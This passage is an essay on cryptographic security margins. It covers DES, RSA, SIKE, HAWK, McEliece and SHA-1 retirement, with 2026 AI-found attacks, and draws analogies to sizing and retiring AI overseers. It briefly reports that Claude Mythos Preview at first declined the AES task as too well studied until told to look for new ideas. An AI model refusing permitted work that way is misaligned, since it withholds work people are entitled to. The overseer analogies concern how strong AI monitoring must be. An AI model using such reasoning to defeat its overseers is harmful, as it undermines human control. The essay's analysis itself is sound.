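| BLAKE2s (hash function) | 10 | 7 | 1.4× |
| ChaCha | 20 | 8 | 2.5× |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 10 | 2.4× |

Aumasson's argument is partly about risk. Like Lenstra and Verheul, he expects most attackers to get in some other way, and he considers an attack that needs 2^200 operations as impossible as one that needs 2^256. He therefore ignores some attacks that a strict count would include. Analysts can distinguish 7.5 rounds of the core of BLAKE2s from a random function, which is more than the 7 rounds he proposes for the whole hash function, but doing so takes 2^184 operations and doesn't break the hash. Another attack covers all 10 rounds of AES with a 128-bit key, but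 it saves only about two bits over exhaustive search and would take more resources in practice.

Other cryptographers want more rounds. In 2009, after new attacks on AES with longer keys, Bruce Schneier recommended designing a cipher with two or three times as many rounds as anyone can break. He suggested 16 rounds for AES with a 128-bit key, which would cut its speed by more than a third. Aumasson's own survey includes a cautionary example, Kravatte, which is a relative of Keccak. Its designers used only 4 rounds in one part and aimed for 128 bits of security. Analysts then found an attack on the full design that needs at most about 2^65 of any resource, though Aumasson doubts that this is a real break.

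One of his calculations also makes an attack on AES that takes 2^100 operations look less feasible than it is. He imagines running the attack on 10 billion processor cores, each trying 10 billion keys a second, and accepting a one-in-a-million chance of success. He says this would take more than twelve thousand years, but by his own figures it would take about twelve thousand seconds, or three and a half hours. Finishing the whole attack would still take some 400 years on a machine nobody is likely to build.

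The evidence since 2020 is mixed. Aumasson has been right so far about AES: analysts had attacked 7 rounds of the 128-bit version by 2000, and the attacks published in July 2026 reached no further. Attacks on ChaCha, however, have improved. Fluri and colleagues list a 2025 attack on 7 rounds that takes about 2^148 operations, 87 bits less than the 2019 figure, and mention another that reaches 7.5 rounds but needs more operations. The 8-round version that Aumasson proposed would have a margin of half a round. The standard version has a margin of more than twelve rounds, so its users have no reason to respond to either attack.

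That is the strongest reason to keep the extra rounds. Manufacturers build ciphers into hardware and firmware that take years to replace, so adding rounds after a surprise is expensive. Removing one round from AES with a 128-bit key speeds it up by only 10%. Aumasson's case for fewer rounds is better for SHA-3, where the speed more than doubles and the proposed 10 rounds are still twice the number that anyone has attacked in practice.

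### What AI did to the margins in 2026

The designers who set these margins allowed for future analysts, but they had human analysts in mind. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on several shortened ciphers and a better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the most detail on AES with a 128-bit key, shortened to 7 of its 10 rounds.

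The attack improves on one that Derbez, Fouque and Jean published in 2013, and Nasr and Carlini explain both in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*. The attacker follows 256 messages that differ in a single byte through four middle rounds of the cipher and records one byte of each result. The structure of AES permits only a tiny fraction of the 2^2048 possible sequences of 256 bytes. The attacker computes the permitted sequences in advance and stores them in a table. After having the cipher's owner encrypt an enormous number of chosen messages, the attacker guesses some bytes of the key, uses the guess to undo the outer rounds, and looks up the resulting sequence. If it is in the table, the guess is probably right.

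In the 2013 attack, one of the guessed bytes affects the sequence through the S-box, the fixed table that AES uses to replace each byte with another. Mythos Preview used the S-box's simple algebraic structure to compute a fingerprint of the sequence that is the same whatever the value of that byte. The attacker no longer has to guess the byte, which cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256. At first the fingerprint took so long to compute that it cancelled the gain, but the model then sped up the computation. The work fell from 2^99 operations to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts, which makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

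The attack still requires 2^105 chosen plaintexts. Collecting them is now by far the largest part of the work, so Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that the overall complexity has not improved. A second version of the attack balances time, data and memory, and reduces the largest of the three from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about six.

Finding the attack took about a week and roughly $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's customer prices. The model first declined to try, on the grounds that AES was too well studied. After a researcher told it to look for new ideas, it found the main one within three days, with only three more substantive prompts. Checking the result took two researchers nearly a month, because they were not cryptographers and had to learn much of the field first, and because nobody can test an attack that takes 2^89 operations by running it.

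They tested the attack in pieces. On a miniature AES with a 24-bit key, the complete attack recovered all eight keys they tried. On the real cipher with 7 rounds, they gave the program the one table entry and the one message that a real attacker would have to search for, and it recovered 50 keys out of 50. They also timed the main steps and measured a speed-up of about 360 times over the 2013 attack, compared with 840 by the most favourable count. *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, by Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026), gives some further support, because it exploits the same part of the S-box to reduce the time and memory of the 2013 attack. They submitted their paper the day after Anthropic's announcement.

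The model achieved more against two other ciphers, Serpent and LEA, which is an international standard for small devices. For each, it turned a theoretical attack into one that people can carry out.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Earlier attack on that many rounds | Attack found by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, 128-bit key | 7 of 10 | 2^99 operations, 2^105 plaintexts | about 2^89 operations, 2^105 plaintexts |
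| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^86 operations, 2^98 pairs of plaintexts | under an hour on a desktop computer, fewer than 2^30 plaintexts |
| Serpent, 128-bit key | 6 of 32 | over 2^90 decryptions, over 2^70 pairs of plaintexts | practical |

The attack on LEA was easy to check because the researchers could pick a random key and watch the program recover it. Anthropic also reports gains of less than tenfold against the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1.

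### Faster attacks and longer attacks

None of these three attacks reduces the margin in rounds. Each reduces the resources needed to attack a version that analysts could already attack. AES still has 3 rounds in reserve, and the new attack on Serpent covers no more than the 9 rounds that analysts had attacked by 2000. Other work on AES in 2026 also stayed within 7 rounds. Shin, Kim and colleagues (*Key-Independent Secret-Key Distinguisher for 7-Round AES*, 2026) and Yan, Tan and Qi (*Related-Differential Distinguishers on up to 7 Rounds of AES*, 2026) looked for ways to tell the output from random data, and Kölbl (*Polytopic Sieving*, 2026) reduced the data needed for a practical attack on 4 rounds.

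A faster attack can still lead to one on more rounds if it saves enough work to offset what another round adds. In an early form of the same family of attacks on AES, going from 5 rounds to 7 raised the number of key bytes to guess from two to nine, which multiplies the guesses by 2^56. A saving of 8 to 10 bits offsets little of that. For LEA the saving is much larger, and Anthropic was still investigating how far the attack extends to 14 rounds.

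The difference between AES and LEA also fits NIST's warning about scrutiny. Researchers have studied AES for 25 years as a standard, and the model improved attacks on it by at most 10 bits. For LEA, it reduced an attack that took 2^86 operations to one that takes an hour on a desktop. An eleven-round margin may therefore offer less protection than it appears to in a cipher that fewer people have studied.

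Some ciphers have little margin left, however it is measured. PRESENT, another standard for small devices, has 31 rounds and an 80-bit key. Fluri and colleagues list an attack on 29 of the rounds that takes about 2^79 operations, barely less than exhaustive search. An attacker would need to extend it by only two rounds to break the full cipher, but each round could add almost no work if the attack is to stay faster than exhaustive search.

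### How well weakened versions predict the full cipher

The method depends on learning about a cipher nobody can break by attacking weaker versions of it. Removing rounds is a good way to make these versions because each round repeats nearly the same operation, and removing one can only make the cipher weaker. Analysts can then attack a series of increasingly difficult versions, ending with the cipher in use. To size an AI overseer this way, developers would need a similar series of overseers, in which they could defeat the weaker ones and knew that each later one was harder to defeat.

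Even with such a series, the next jump may differ in size from the last, as the uneven jumps between 5, 6 and 7 rounds of AES show. A technique that works on a short version may also fail completely on a longer one. This is why designers add several rounds instead of one and don't try to calculate the full cipher's strength from the trend.

Weakening a scheme by means other than removing rounds is riskier. Fluri and colleagues had to do this for many of the 191 schemes in a benchmark they built to measure how well AI models find attacks. They removed rounds from AES and ChaCha in the usual way, but many other schemes have no rounds, or no established way to shorten them. For these, they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to propose smaller parameters that would leave attacks requiring between 2^30 and 2^80 operations. They could not reliably verify that a variant fell in this range. Some variants also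 contained flaws that the full scheme did not have, and the models under test exploited them, so those breaks give no information about the full schemes.

Testing weakened versions can also lead to the opposite error, missing a weakness in the full scheme. The benchmark includes 142 schemes for which the researchers found no published practical attack. Five AI models each broke between 6 and 12 of these at full strength, in some cases through gaps in the specification or faults in the code. Two of the models independently found how to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, a scheme that encrypts messages and protects them against tampering, with only two queries to the unmodified scheme. They exploited a design flaw that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had reported. Aumasson's claim that enough rounds make a cipher secure explicitly excludes flaws that do not depend on the number of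 rounds, and attacking shortened versions is a poor way to look for such flaws.

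## Where the projections failed and where they held

Cryptographers can check their key sizes against about fifty years of public record. Whether a longer key would have saved a failed scheme depends mostly on the cause of the failure: cheaper computers, gradually improving algorithms, a sudden mathematical discovery, or a mistake outside the cryptography.

### Cheaper computing

DES failed because computing became cheap, as its critics had predicted. In 1977, the cipher's first year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a $20 million machine that would search the 56-bit keys in parallel and find the right one in about 12 hours. Lenstra and Verheul list the designs that followed. The last column gives the cost of finding one key in dollar-days, the unit Lenstra used in 2004.

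| Year | Machine | Price | Expected search time | Dollar-days per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | proposal | $20 million | 12 hours | 10 million |
| 1980 | the same proposal, corrected | $50 million | 2 days | 100 million |
| 1993 | Wiener's detailed design | $1 million | 3.5 hours | 150,000 |
| 1998 | a machine that engineers built | $130,000 | 112 hours | 610,000 |

The 1977 proposal was too optimistic by a factor of ten, but with computing power doubling every 18 months, that error amounted to only five years of progress. By 1997 an attacker didn't need special chips. Volunteers working over the Internet found a DES key in about four months, doing as much work as 3,500 PCs would do in that time.

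A few more bits would have offset all of this. With a 64-bit key, the 1998 machine would have needed more than three years per key. The key was short largely for political reasons. According to a declassified internal history of the US National Security Agency, the agency tried to persuade IBM, the cipher's designer, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. The agency's job included reading foreign communications, so it had an interest in a cipher whose keys only a very rich attacker could search.

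Export controls had the same effect on other products. In December 1998, months after the $130,000 machine had found its first key, the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to limit keys exported without a licence to 56 bits for specialised products and 64 bits for mass-market ones. Lenstra and Verheul wrote that such keys did not adequately protect most commercial applications, which they found unsurprising given the agreement's purpose.

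The design of DES held up much better than its key length. Lenstra and Verheul knew of no published attack substantially faster than trying every key, despite more than twenty years of research on the cipher. Users who needed more strength could run the same cipher three times with two different keys, for a combined key of 112 bits.

### Steady progress in factoring

In August 1977, Martin Gardner introduced RSA to readers of *Scientific American* with a message encrypted under a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129. He quoted an estimate by Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, that factoring a number of about this size would take 40 quadrillion years with the best known method and the fastest computer of the day. Volunteers using about 1,600 computers factored RSA-129 in April 1994, after eight months.

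Most of the error was in the estimate itself, since faster hardware explains little of it. If speed doubles every 18 months, computers become about 2,600 times as fast in seventeen years. By the original forecast, 1,600 such computers sharing the work would still have needed about ten billion years. In early 1978 Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the full description of RSA, which included a formula for the number of operations a faster factoring method would need. For RSA-129 the formula gives about 19,000 years on a computer that performs a million operations a second. *Computing Power, Key Length and Cryptanalysis. An Unending Battle?* (Dasso, Funes and colleagues, 2018) puts the volunteers' effort at 5,000 Mips Years, or 5,000 years at a million instructions a second. An operation in the formula may take many instructions, so the match is rough, but the formula came far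 closer than the famous forecast.

The 1978 paper also recommended 200-digit numbers, to leave a margin for future developments. Nobody publicly factored an RSA challenge number of that length until 2005, so the margin lasted 27 years, even though researchers invented two new families of factoring methods in that time.

The second of these families, the number field sieve, shows how large a single improvement can be. Factoring a 130-digit number with it in 1996 took 1,000 Mips Years, a fifth of what the slightly shorter RSA-129 had taken two years before. Later forecasts assumed the same method and missed by much less. Extrapolation from the 130-digit number gave 33,600 Mips Years for a 512-bit key, and extrapolation from a 140-digit number factored in early 1999 gave 16,800. The key actually took 8,400 that August. Both forecasts erred in the dangerous direction by overestimating the key's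 strength, but only by two bits and one bit respectively.

Lenstra and Verheul's model accounts for this drift, since its default rates halve the cost of factoring every nine months at a fixed budget. Dasso and colleagues use the formula for the number field sieve to calculate that a 768-bit number is about 6,100 times as hard to factor as a 512-bit one, a difference of 12.6 halvings. Starting from August 1999, a team with the same budget should therefore have factored a 768-bit number in early 2009, and one did so that December.

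After that, public records fell well behind the model's projections. In 2018, the 768-bit number was still the largest RSA number known to have been factored. In February 2020 a team that included Emmanuel Thomé factored an 829-bit number, nine years later than the model implies. The model puts a 1,024-bit factorisation in late 2016. This error is on the safe side for users, though a public record also depends on somebody being willing to pay for it, and a secret attacker may be further ahead.

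Dasso and colleagues offer a confirmation that looks more exact but deserves less weight, because it compares the elapsed times of two teams that used different numbers of machines, six years apart. In 2015 researchers factored a 512-bit number in under four hours on rented cloud computers, for $75. Multiplying four hours by 6,100 gives 24,567 hours for a 768-bit number (without rounding), only 14% more than the 21,600 hours the 2009 team took. The $75 price is more informative because it shows how little protection a key offers once its lifetime is over.

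### Structural breaks: knapsacks and SIKE

In the knapsack schemes of the late 1970s, the public key was a list of numbers. The sender added up the numbers that corresponded to the 1s in the message, and an eavesdropper had to work out which numbers made up the total. That is hard for most lists, but it is easy when each number is larger than the sum of all those before it. The key's owner started with a list of this easy kind and disguised it by multiplication. In 1982 Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise. The work his attack required grew so slowly with the length of the list that no usable key would have been long enough to prevent it.

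SIKE failed in much the same way forty years later. It was a candidate in the fourth round of NIST's competition for encryption that resists quantum computers, and its secret was a path between two elliptic curves. To make the exchange work, each party also had to publish where the path sends certain points. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to recover the path from those points. Fernandez (2026) notes in *Beyond LWE* that the attack's running time is polynomial, meaning it grows only as a fixed power of the key length. The attack broke the smallest version in about an hour on an ordinary computer, and the largest, which its designers had meant to match AES with a 256-bit key, in about 21 hours.

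Fernandez also mentions Rainbow, a signature scheme that was a finalist in the same competition. In 2022, Ward Beullens found an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. Neither this attack nor the one on SIKE used a quantum computer, although both schemes were developed because of the threat from quantum computers.

### HAWK, where a larger key would have worked

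HAWK had reached the third round of a separate NIST competition for signature schemes. Its security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The secret key is a way of rotating a simple grid, and the public key describes the result without revealing the rotation. In July 2026, Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK alongside the one on AES. The attack relies on a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to exploit. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK.

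A researcher who was not an expert on lattices directed the attack, which took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. HAWK had already survived two years of expert review. Two copies of the model investigated the idea together. One rejected it as infeasible, and the other found a way to make it work.

An attacker who uses the symmetry can recover a key by finding the shortest vector in a lattice of n/2 + 1 dimensions, where n is the number in the version's name. Fernandez gives the estimates for the two larger versions, and Anthropic gives those for the smallest, HAWK-256.

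| Version | Estimated work before | Estimated work after | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 26 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 42 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 106 |

Anthropic describes this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, in the sense that a user now needs a key twice as long for the same security. Measured in bits, the loss of security is smaller, between 28% and 41%. The researchers recovered a HAWK-256 key in hours on a single server, but the attack is still impractical against the larger versions.

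A security margin could have made up for the attack, because the work needed to break a key still grows exponentially with the key's size. Even after the attack, HAWK-1024 is stronger than HAWK-512 was supposed to be. But the margin would have had to be proportional to the key size. A fixed margin of 42 bits, enough to offset 63 years of hardware improvement at the usual rate, would have kept HAWK-512 at its intended strength but left HAWK-1024 more than 60 bits short.

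The designers withdrew HAWK anyway. Press reports that Fernandez cites give the date as 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement. NIST had already standardised one lattice signature scheme, ML-DSA, and was preparing a standard for another, Falcon. HAWK was attractive because it was simpler and more efficient. Doubling its keys would have restored its strength but made it slower and its signatures larger, so users would have had little reason to prefer it to schemes without a recent break.

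### McEliece in 2026

Robert McEliece's 1978 encryption scheme had a reputation as the cautious choice. Its public key is a large matrix that describes an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can repair errors. The sender encodes a message and deliberately adds errors. The key's owner can remove them because they know the code's special structure, which the published matrix disguises.

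An attacker can try to decode the message as if the code were random, which is called generic decoding, or try to uncover the code's hidden structure. Until recently, uncovering the structure would have taken more than 2^3000 operations even for the smallest version of Classic McEliece, the modern form of the scheme. Its designers therefore set its security levels by the difficulty of generic decoding.

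Users and agencies trusted the result. A guideline quoted in the mailing-list thread *BSI Status of quantum computer development* recommends Classic McEliece and another scheme, FrodoKEM, as having "a high security margin against future attacks". The website *The McEliece cryptosystem* lists similar endorsements from Germany's BSI between 2020 and 2026, along with products that use McEliece, such as the Mullvad VPN.

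The first warning came in 2024, when the mailing-list thread *Structural analysis of McEliece asymptotically better than generic decoding* announced a way to tell a McEliece public key from a random matrix. The method beat generic decoding for sufficiently large keys, though not yet for keys of practical size. More structural attacks followed. In June 2026 the design team replied to the latest one (Classic McEliece, 2026), placing it in a long series of papers, some of which had called their own or related work a breakthrough. The team also recalled a 2002 paper that had announced a similar threat to ciphers such as AES. That threat never materialised, so the comparison was reasonable at the time.

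Two months later, *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, 2026) presented a much faster way to tell a public key from a random matrix. The method sets aside one column of the matrix being tested, computes polynomials that vanish to a certain order at all the other columns, and checks whether they also vanish at the one set aside. They always do for a real key, but often don't for a random matrix. The running time is n^O(log n), where n is the length of the code. This grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential.

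Ghoshal and colleagues prove that their method for recognising keys works, but recognising a key does not break it, and the designers had never claimed that their keys look random. The team extends the method to decrypting messages only under unproved assumptions, and calls its improved estimates not yet practical. Ivezic (2026), in *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding*, reports that the team could not run the decryption attack from start to finish even on a small key of the right type, and that recognising a full-size key would need at least 13 exabytes of storage.

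Other researchers soon turned the method into attacks that recover the private key. *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece* (Saarinen, 2026) and *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes* (Vedenev, 2026) estimate how many operations these attacks need for the five standard sizes. Neither count includes moving data in and out of memory.

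| Attack | What it achieves | Bit operations across the five sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Generic decoding | recovers a message | 2^151 to 2^287 |
| Ghoshal and colleagues | recognises a public key | 2^114 to 2^124 |
| Saarinen | recovers the private key, under assumptions | 2^127 to 2^145 |
| Vedenev | recovers the private key, under assumptions | 2^90 to 2^101 |

Apon (2026) disputed Vedenev's figures in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, arguing that equations treated as independent in the first version of the attack mostly repeat one another, so the attack would take more than 2^1500 operations against the largest size. Vedenev replaced the attack in October and says the objection does not apply to the new version. He has used the new version to solve three public challenges, two of them previously unsolved.

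Those challenge keys are small. The smallest version of Classic McEliece uses a code defined by 768 independent equations. The largest key recovered in *Packing Stern into L2* (2026), by a different method, has 153. The same work reduced the time to recover a key with 126 equations from 57 minutes on thousands of processor cores to 19 minutes on eight graphics chips. Fernandez points out that researchers have tested the assumptions behind the low estimates only on problems with up to about ten million unknowns, whereas a full-size attack has hundreds of billions or more. He cites an estimate that a single run of the main computation would take between 7 and 420 years on a hypothetical machine with up to 1.5 petabytes of memory.

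Classic McEliece is therefore unbroken in practice, but its margin has shrunk, and nobody can yet state the loss to within 30 bits. Longer keys would do little to restore the margin. The largest version's public key is about five times as long as the smallest's, which makes generic decoding 136 bits harder but the recognition method of Ghoshal and colleagues only 10 bits harder.

BSI responded in a note of 29 September. According to Fernandez, the agency found no practical attack on the sizes it recommends, but it advised against using Classic McEliece in new products and otherwise recommended it only alongside a conventional scheme.

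### Schemes that held

Lenstra and Verheul found that, as of 2001, the best attack on well-chosen elliptic curves dated from 1978 and had since improved by a factor of only about 1.4, or half a bit of security, apart from a method for sharing the work among many processors. Attacks on special types of curve appeared regularly and often destroyed those curves' security completely. The general assumption of no progress was right for the curves it covered, but implementers liked the special curves because they were easier to program.

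RSA did well once its users treated mathematical progress as something to expect. The 2001 model called for 1,028 bits to last until 2002. In public, at least, a key of almost that length outlived its recommended date by 18 years and more. AES has kept its full strength in practice too. (In December 2026 two AI companies announced weaknesses in some algorithms now in use, which they declined to name.)

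The standard lattice schemes have survived two serious alarms. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for the mathematical problem underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA, then withdrew the claim that month after two readers independently found the same error. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose 1994 work inspired the quantum algorithm that threatens RSA, announced a fast quantum algorithm for a closely related problem. Within days another cryptographer identified a false step, and on 15 August three others published a proof that the method cannot work efficiently. Simon has not withdrawn the claim, but Fernandez finds that his reply does not remove the obstacle. Anyone who abandoned lattices immediately after either announcement would have migrated unnecessarily, possibly to McEliece.

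### Failures outside the model

Lenstra and Verheul's remark that nearly all failures come from protocols and passwords also applies where the projections held, because a system can fail even when its encryption scheme keeps its full strength. They give the example of PGP, a program for encrypting email, whose keys were long enough at the time. Users protected their private keys with passwords, and a random password of nine letters and digits has about 2^54 possible values. An attacker who could copy the protected key from the user's computer therefore had a slightly easier search than breaking DES. A longer encryption key would not have changed this.

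Programming errors can also let attackers bypass the key. Before Claude Mythos Preview found its attack on HAWK, it had found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data. These came from mistakes in the code, not flaws in the algorithms. Designers can add a margin against some weaknesses outside the key, for example by requiring longer passwords, but they have to know which component will fail. That is why Lenstra and Verheul told readers to apply their key sizes only after satisfying themselves that the whole system was sound.

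### What the absorbed failures have in common

For the mathematical failures, we can compare how much a larger key adds to the work of the best known attack. The RSA figure follows from the effort Dasso and colleagues calculate for each key length, and the SIKE figure from the running times of the 2022 attack.

| Scheme | Increase in size | Work added |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher without a shortcut | 56-bit key to 112-bit key | 56 bits |
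| HAWK, after the 2026 attack | HAWK-512 to HAWK-1024 | 74 bits |
| RSA | 1,024 bits to 2,048 bits | 30 bits |
| Classic McEliece, recognition of a key | smallest to largest version | 10 bits |
| SIKE, after the 2022 attack | smallest to largest version | about 4 bits |

In the first three rows, the defender can stay ahead of the attacker by using a larger key. Margins compensated for failures only in schemes of this type. Whether the larger key is worthwhile depends on the overhead it adds, which was small for symmetric ciphers, tolerable for RSA, and too large for HAWK to remain viable, because competing schemes did the same job.

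The failures that margins absorbed also came in small steps. Lenstra and Verheul list fifteen advances in factoring and a closely related problem since the early 1970s. Together these reduced security by about 17 bits, little more than one bit per advance and about as much as 25 years of faster hardware. HAWK-512 lost 42 bits to a single advance. A 20-bit margin would have covered all fifteen factoring advances but less than half of the loss to HAWK-512.

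Because the attacks improved in small steps, users could also measure how quickly the margin was shrinking. Researchers published a new factoring record every few years, so users could move to longer keys before theirs failed. The hash function SHA-1 also weakened in stages. Users of McEliece had two years between the first asymptotic warning and an estimate that an attack would take less work than generic decoding at practical sizes. HAWK's designers learned of the attack in June 2026 and had withdrawn the scheme by the end of July.

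## Retiring a cryptographic scheme by a set date

HAWK's designers could withdraw it within weeks because it was still a candidate and almost nobody depended on it. Removing a scheme that runs in browsers, routers and payment terminals takes years. Standards bodies therefore announce the end date in advance and withdraw permission in stages.

### What each stage permits

NIST gives each algorithm and key length a status. One scheme can have different statuses for different uses, because using a weak scheme to protect new data is usually riskier than using it to read old data.

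| Status | Encrypting or signing something new | Decrypting or checking something old |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | allowed | allowed |
| Deprecated | allowed, but the user must accept some risk | allowed |
| Disallowed | forbidden | forbidden, unless NIST permits legacy use |
| Legacy use | forbidden | allowed, with some risk |

Deprecation gives users time to move to another scheme while warning them that continued use is risky. Legacy use is allowed because people still need old records after the algorithms that protect them are retired. A court may have to check a signature from 2009, and a hospital still has to read its old records. Anyone who accepts old signatures needs independent evidence of their dates, since a forger can backdate a new signature.

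### SHA-1, from the first attack to retirement

NIST published SHA-1, a hash function that reduces an input to a 160-bit fingerprint, in 1995. Finding a collision (two inputs with the same fingerprint) by trial takes about 2^80 operations. Websites relied on SHA-1 for their certificates, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular site. The authority signs only the certificate's fingerprint, so an attacker who can build two certificates with the same fingerprint can get the harmless one signed and copy the signature onto the other.

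In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack that could find collisions in the hash function SHA-1 with about 2^69 operations, some 2,000 times fewer than brute force needs. A year later NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and by the end of 2010 at the latest. In January 2011, after that deadline had passed, NIST extended it by three years, deprecating SHA-1 for new signatures through 2013 and disallowing it from 2014. When the ban took effect, the survey company Netcraft found that more than nine in ten website certificates still used SHA-1.

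Browser makers had more success, because a browser can refuse a certificate. Microsoft announced in November 2013 that certificate authorities would have to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates by January 2016 and that Windows would reject them a year later. In September 2014 Google announced that Chrome would show increasingly severe warnings for sites that kept using them.

The cost of attacking SHA-1 fell faster than expected. In 2012 Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, estimated that finding a collision would cost $2.8 million that year, $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. In October 2015 Marc Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin found a collision in SHA-1's inner function and estimated that a full collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000, already less than Walker had forecast for 2018. At the time, certificate authorities were considering a proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates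 through 2016, which its sponsor then withdrew.

Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017. On 23 February, a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published the first SHA-1 collision, a pair of different PDF files with the same fingerprint. Finding it took about 2^63 operations, equivalent to 6,500 years on a single processor plus 110 years on a single graphics chip.

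Going by the public record, Chrome's users were therefore safe by about four weeks. But at Walker's prices, an intelligence agency could have afforded a collision in 2012, more than four years before any major browser would have rejected the resulting certificate. The history of MD5, an older hash function, shows the worry was realistic. Researchers published MD5 collisions in 2004, and the spying program Flame, which analysts discovered in 2012, used an MD5 collision to pass as Microsoft software.

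In December 2022 NIST set a deadline of 31 December 2030 for ending SHA-1's remaining uses. The deadline falls almost 26 years after the first attack and almost 14 after the first collision. Some of the delay is harmless, because certain uses of SHA-1 don't depend on collisions being hard to find. Some of it comes from equipment that nobody can update. In 2016 the payment company Worldpay asked for new SHA-1 certificates after the cut-off because thousands of its card terminals could not check certificates that used a newer hash function. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, agreed to an exception.

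The official warning came within about a year of the attack, so lack of knowledge did not cause the lag. Website owners switched when browsers were about to turn visitors away. A retirement date for an AI overseer would also need someone with the power to stop developers from relying on the overseer after that date.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the question of when to start migrating to a comparison of three periods:

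- x, the years the data must stay secret
- y, the years the migration will take
- z, the years until someone can break the present scheme

If x + y > z, it is already too late to protect everything. Data that a user encrypts with the old scheme on the last day of the migration must stay secret for another x years, but the scheme will be broken before those years are over.

Suppose a hospital starts an 8-year migration to a new encryption scheme at the beginning of 2027. Its records must stay secret for 25 years, and it expects the old scheme to be broken in 20 years, at the beginning of 2047. The secrecy period and the migration add up to 33 years, 13 more than the 20 before the expected break. Those 13 years run from the beginning of 2022 to the end of 2034, because records encrypted with the old scheme in that period will still be sensitive in 2047. A faster migration could remove up to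 eight of those years, but nothing can protect records from 2022 to 2026 that an attacker has already copied.

If the break were expected in 35 years instead of 20, the same hospital would have two years to spare. If a new attack then moved the expected break ten years earlier, the hospital would be eight years late, even though its plans hadn't changed.

Users differ most in x, the time their data must stay secret. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), on SMBlog, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while he doesn't much care who can read his Amazon purchase history in 75 years. Even if migration took no time, a 75-year secret would be safe only if the break were more than 75 years away.

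### Recorded traffic and forged signatures

Encryption can fail retroactively because an attacker can store encrypted data now and read it once the scheme is broken. The NSA warned in December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that upgrading both ends of a connection next year won't remove the copy held by someone who recorded today's traffic.

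A website, by contrast, uses a signature to prove its identity at the moment a visitor connects, so an attacker who learns to forge signatures in 2040 cannot go back and impersonate the site in 2030. For signatures of this kind x is zero, and the migration only has to finish before the break. Contracts and other documents that people may dispute decades later are an exception, since a forger could later produce a contract falsely dated 2026. Owners of such documents can have them signed again with a newer scheme before the old one fails.

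Signatures are harder to migrate, however. Each browser or device holds a list of root keys belonging to the authorities it trusts, and accepts any certificate that leads back to one of them. Adding a stronger root to the list prepares the device for the change but doesn't protect it, because an attacker who can forge certificates under an old root can still deceive any device that trusts that root. The migration is therefore complete only when every old root has been removed.

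An AI overseer that blocks harmful actions as they happen resembles a signature check, because it only has to be strong enough at the time of the check. Developers may even be able to repair some past failures by running a stronger overseer over stored outputs, whereas nobody can re-encrypt traffic that an attacker has already copied.

### The planned move to post-quantum schemes

A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody is known to have one, so the official timetables allow several years for replacing both with post-quantum schemes. The main replacements are two lattice schemes, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

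NIST set out its dates for retiring RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography in October 2026, in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). It will deprecate both after 2030 at all approved key sizes, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). The 2024 draft would have deprecated only the weakest approved keys, such as 2,048-bit RSA, at that point. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that NIST will disallow both entirely after 2035.

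The NSA has its own list of approved algorithms, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), for systems that handle classified or military information. It permits only the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA for general use. New purchases must comply from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). OODA Loop lists the NSA's expected dates for different kinds of equipment.

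Other federal agencies follow memorandum M-26-15, which the director of the White House budget office issued on 24 June 2026 (Vought, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). It divides the work into five phases, starting with an inventory of where each agency uses cryptography, followed by trials from 2027. Agencies must prioritize their most important systems and any holding data they expect to still be sensitive in 2030, so priority depends partly on Mosca's x.

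| Date | Rule | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | CNSA 2.0 | new purchases use post-quantum schemes |
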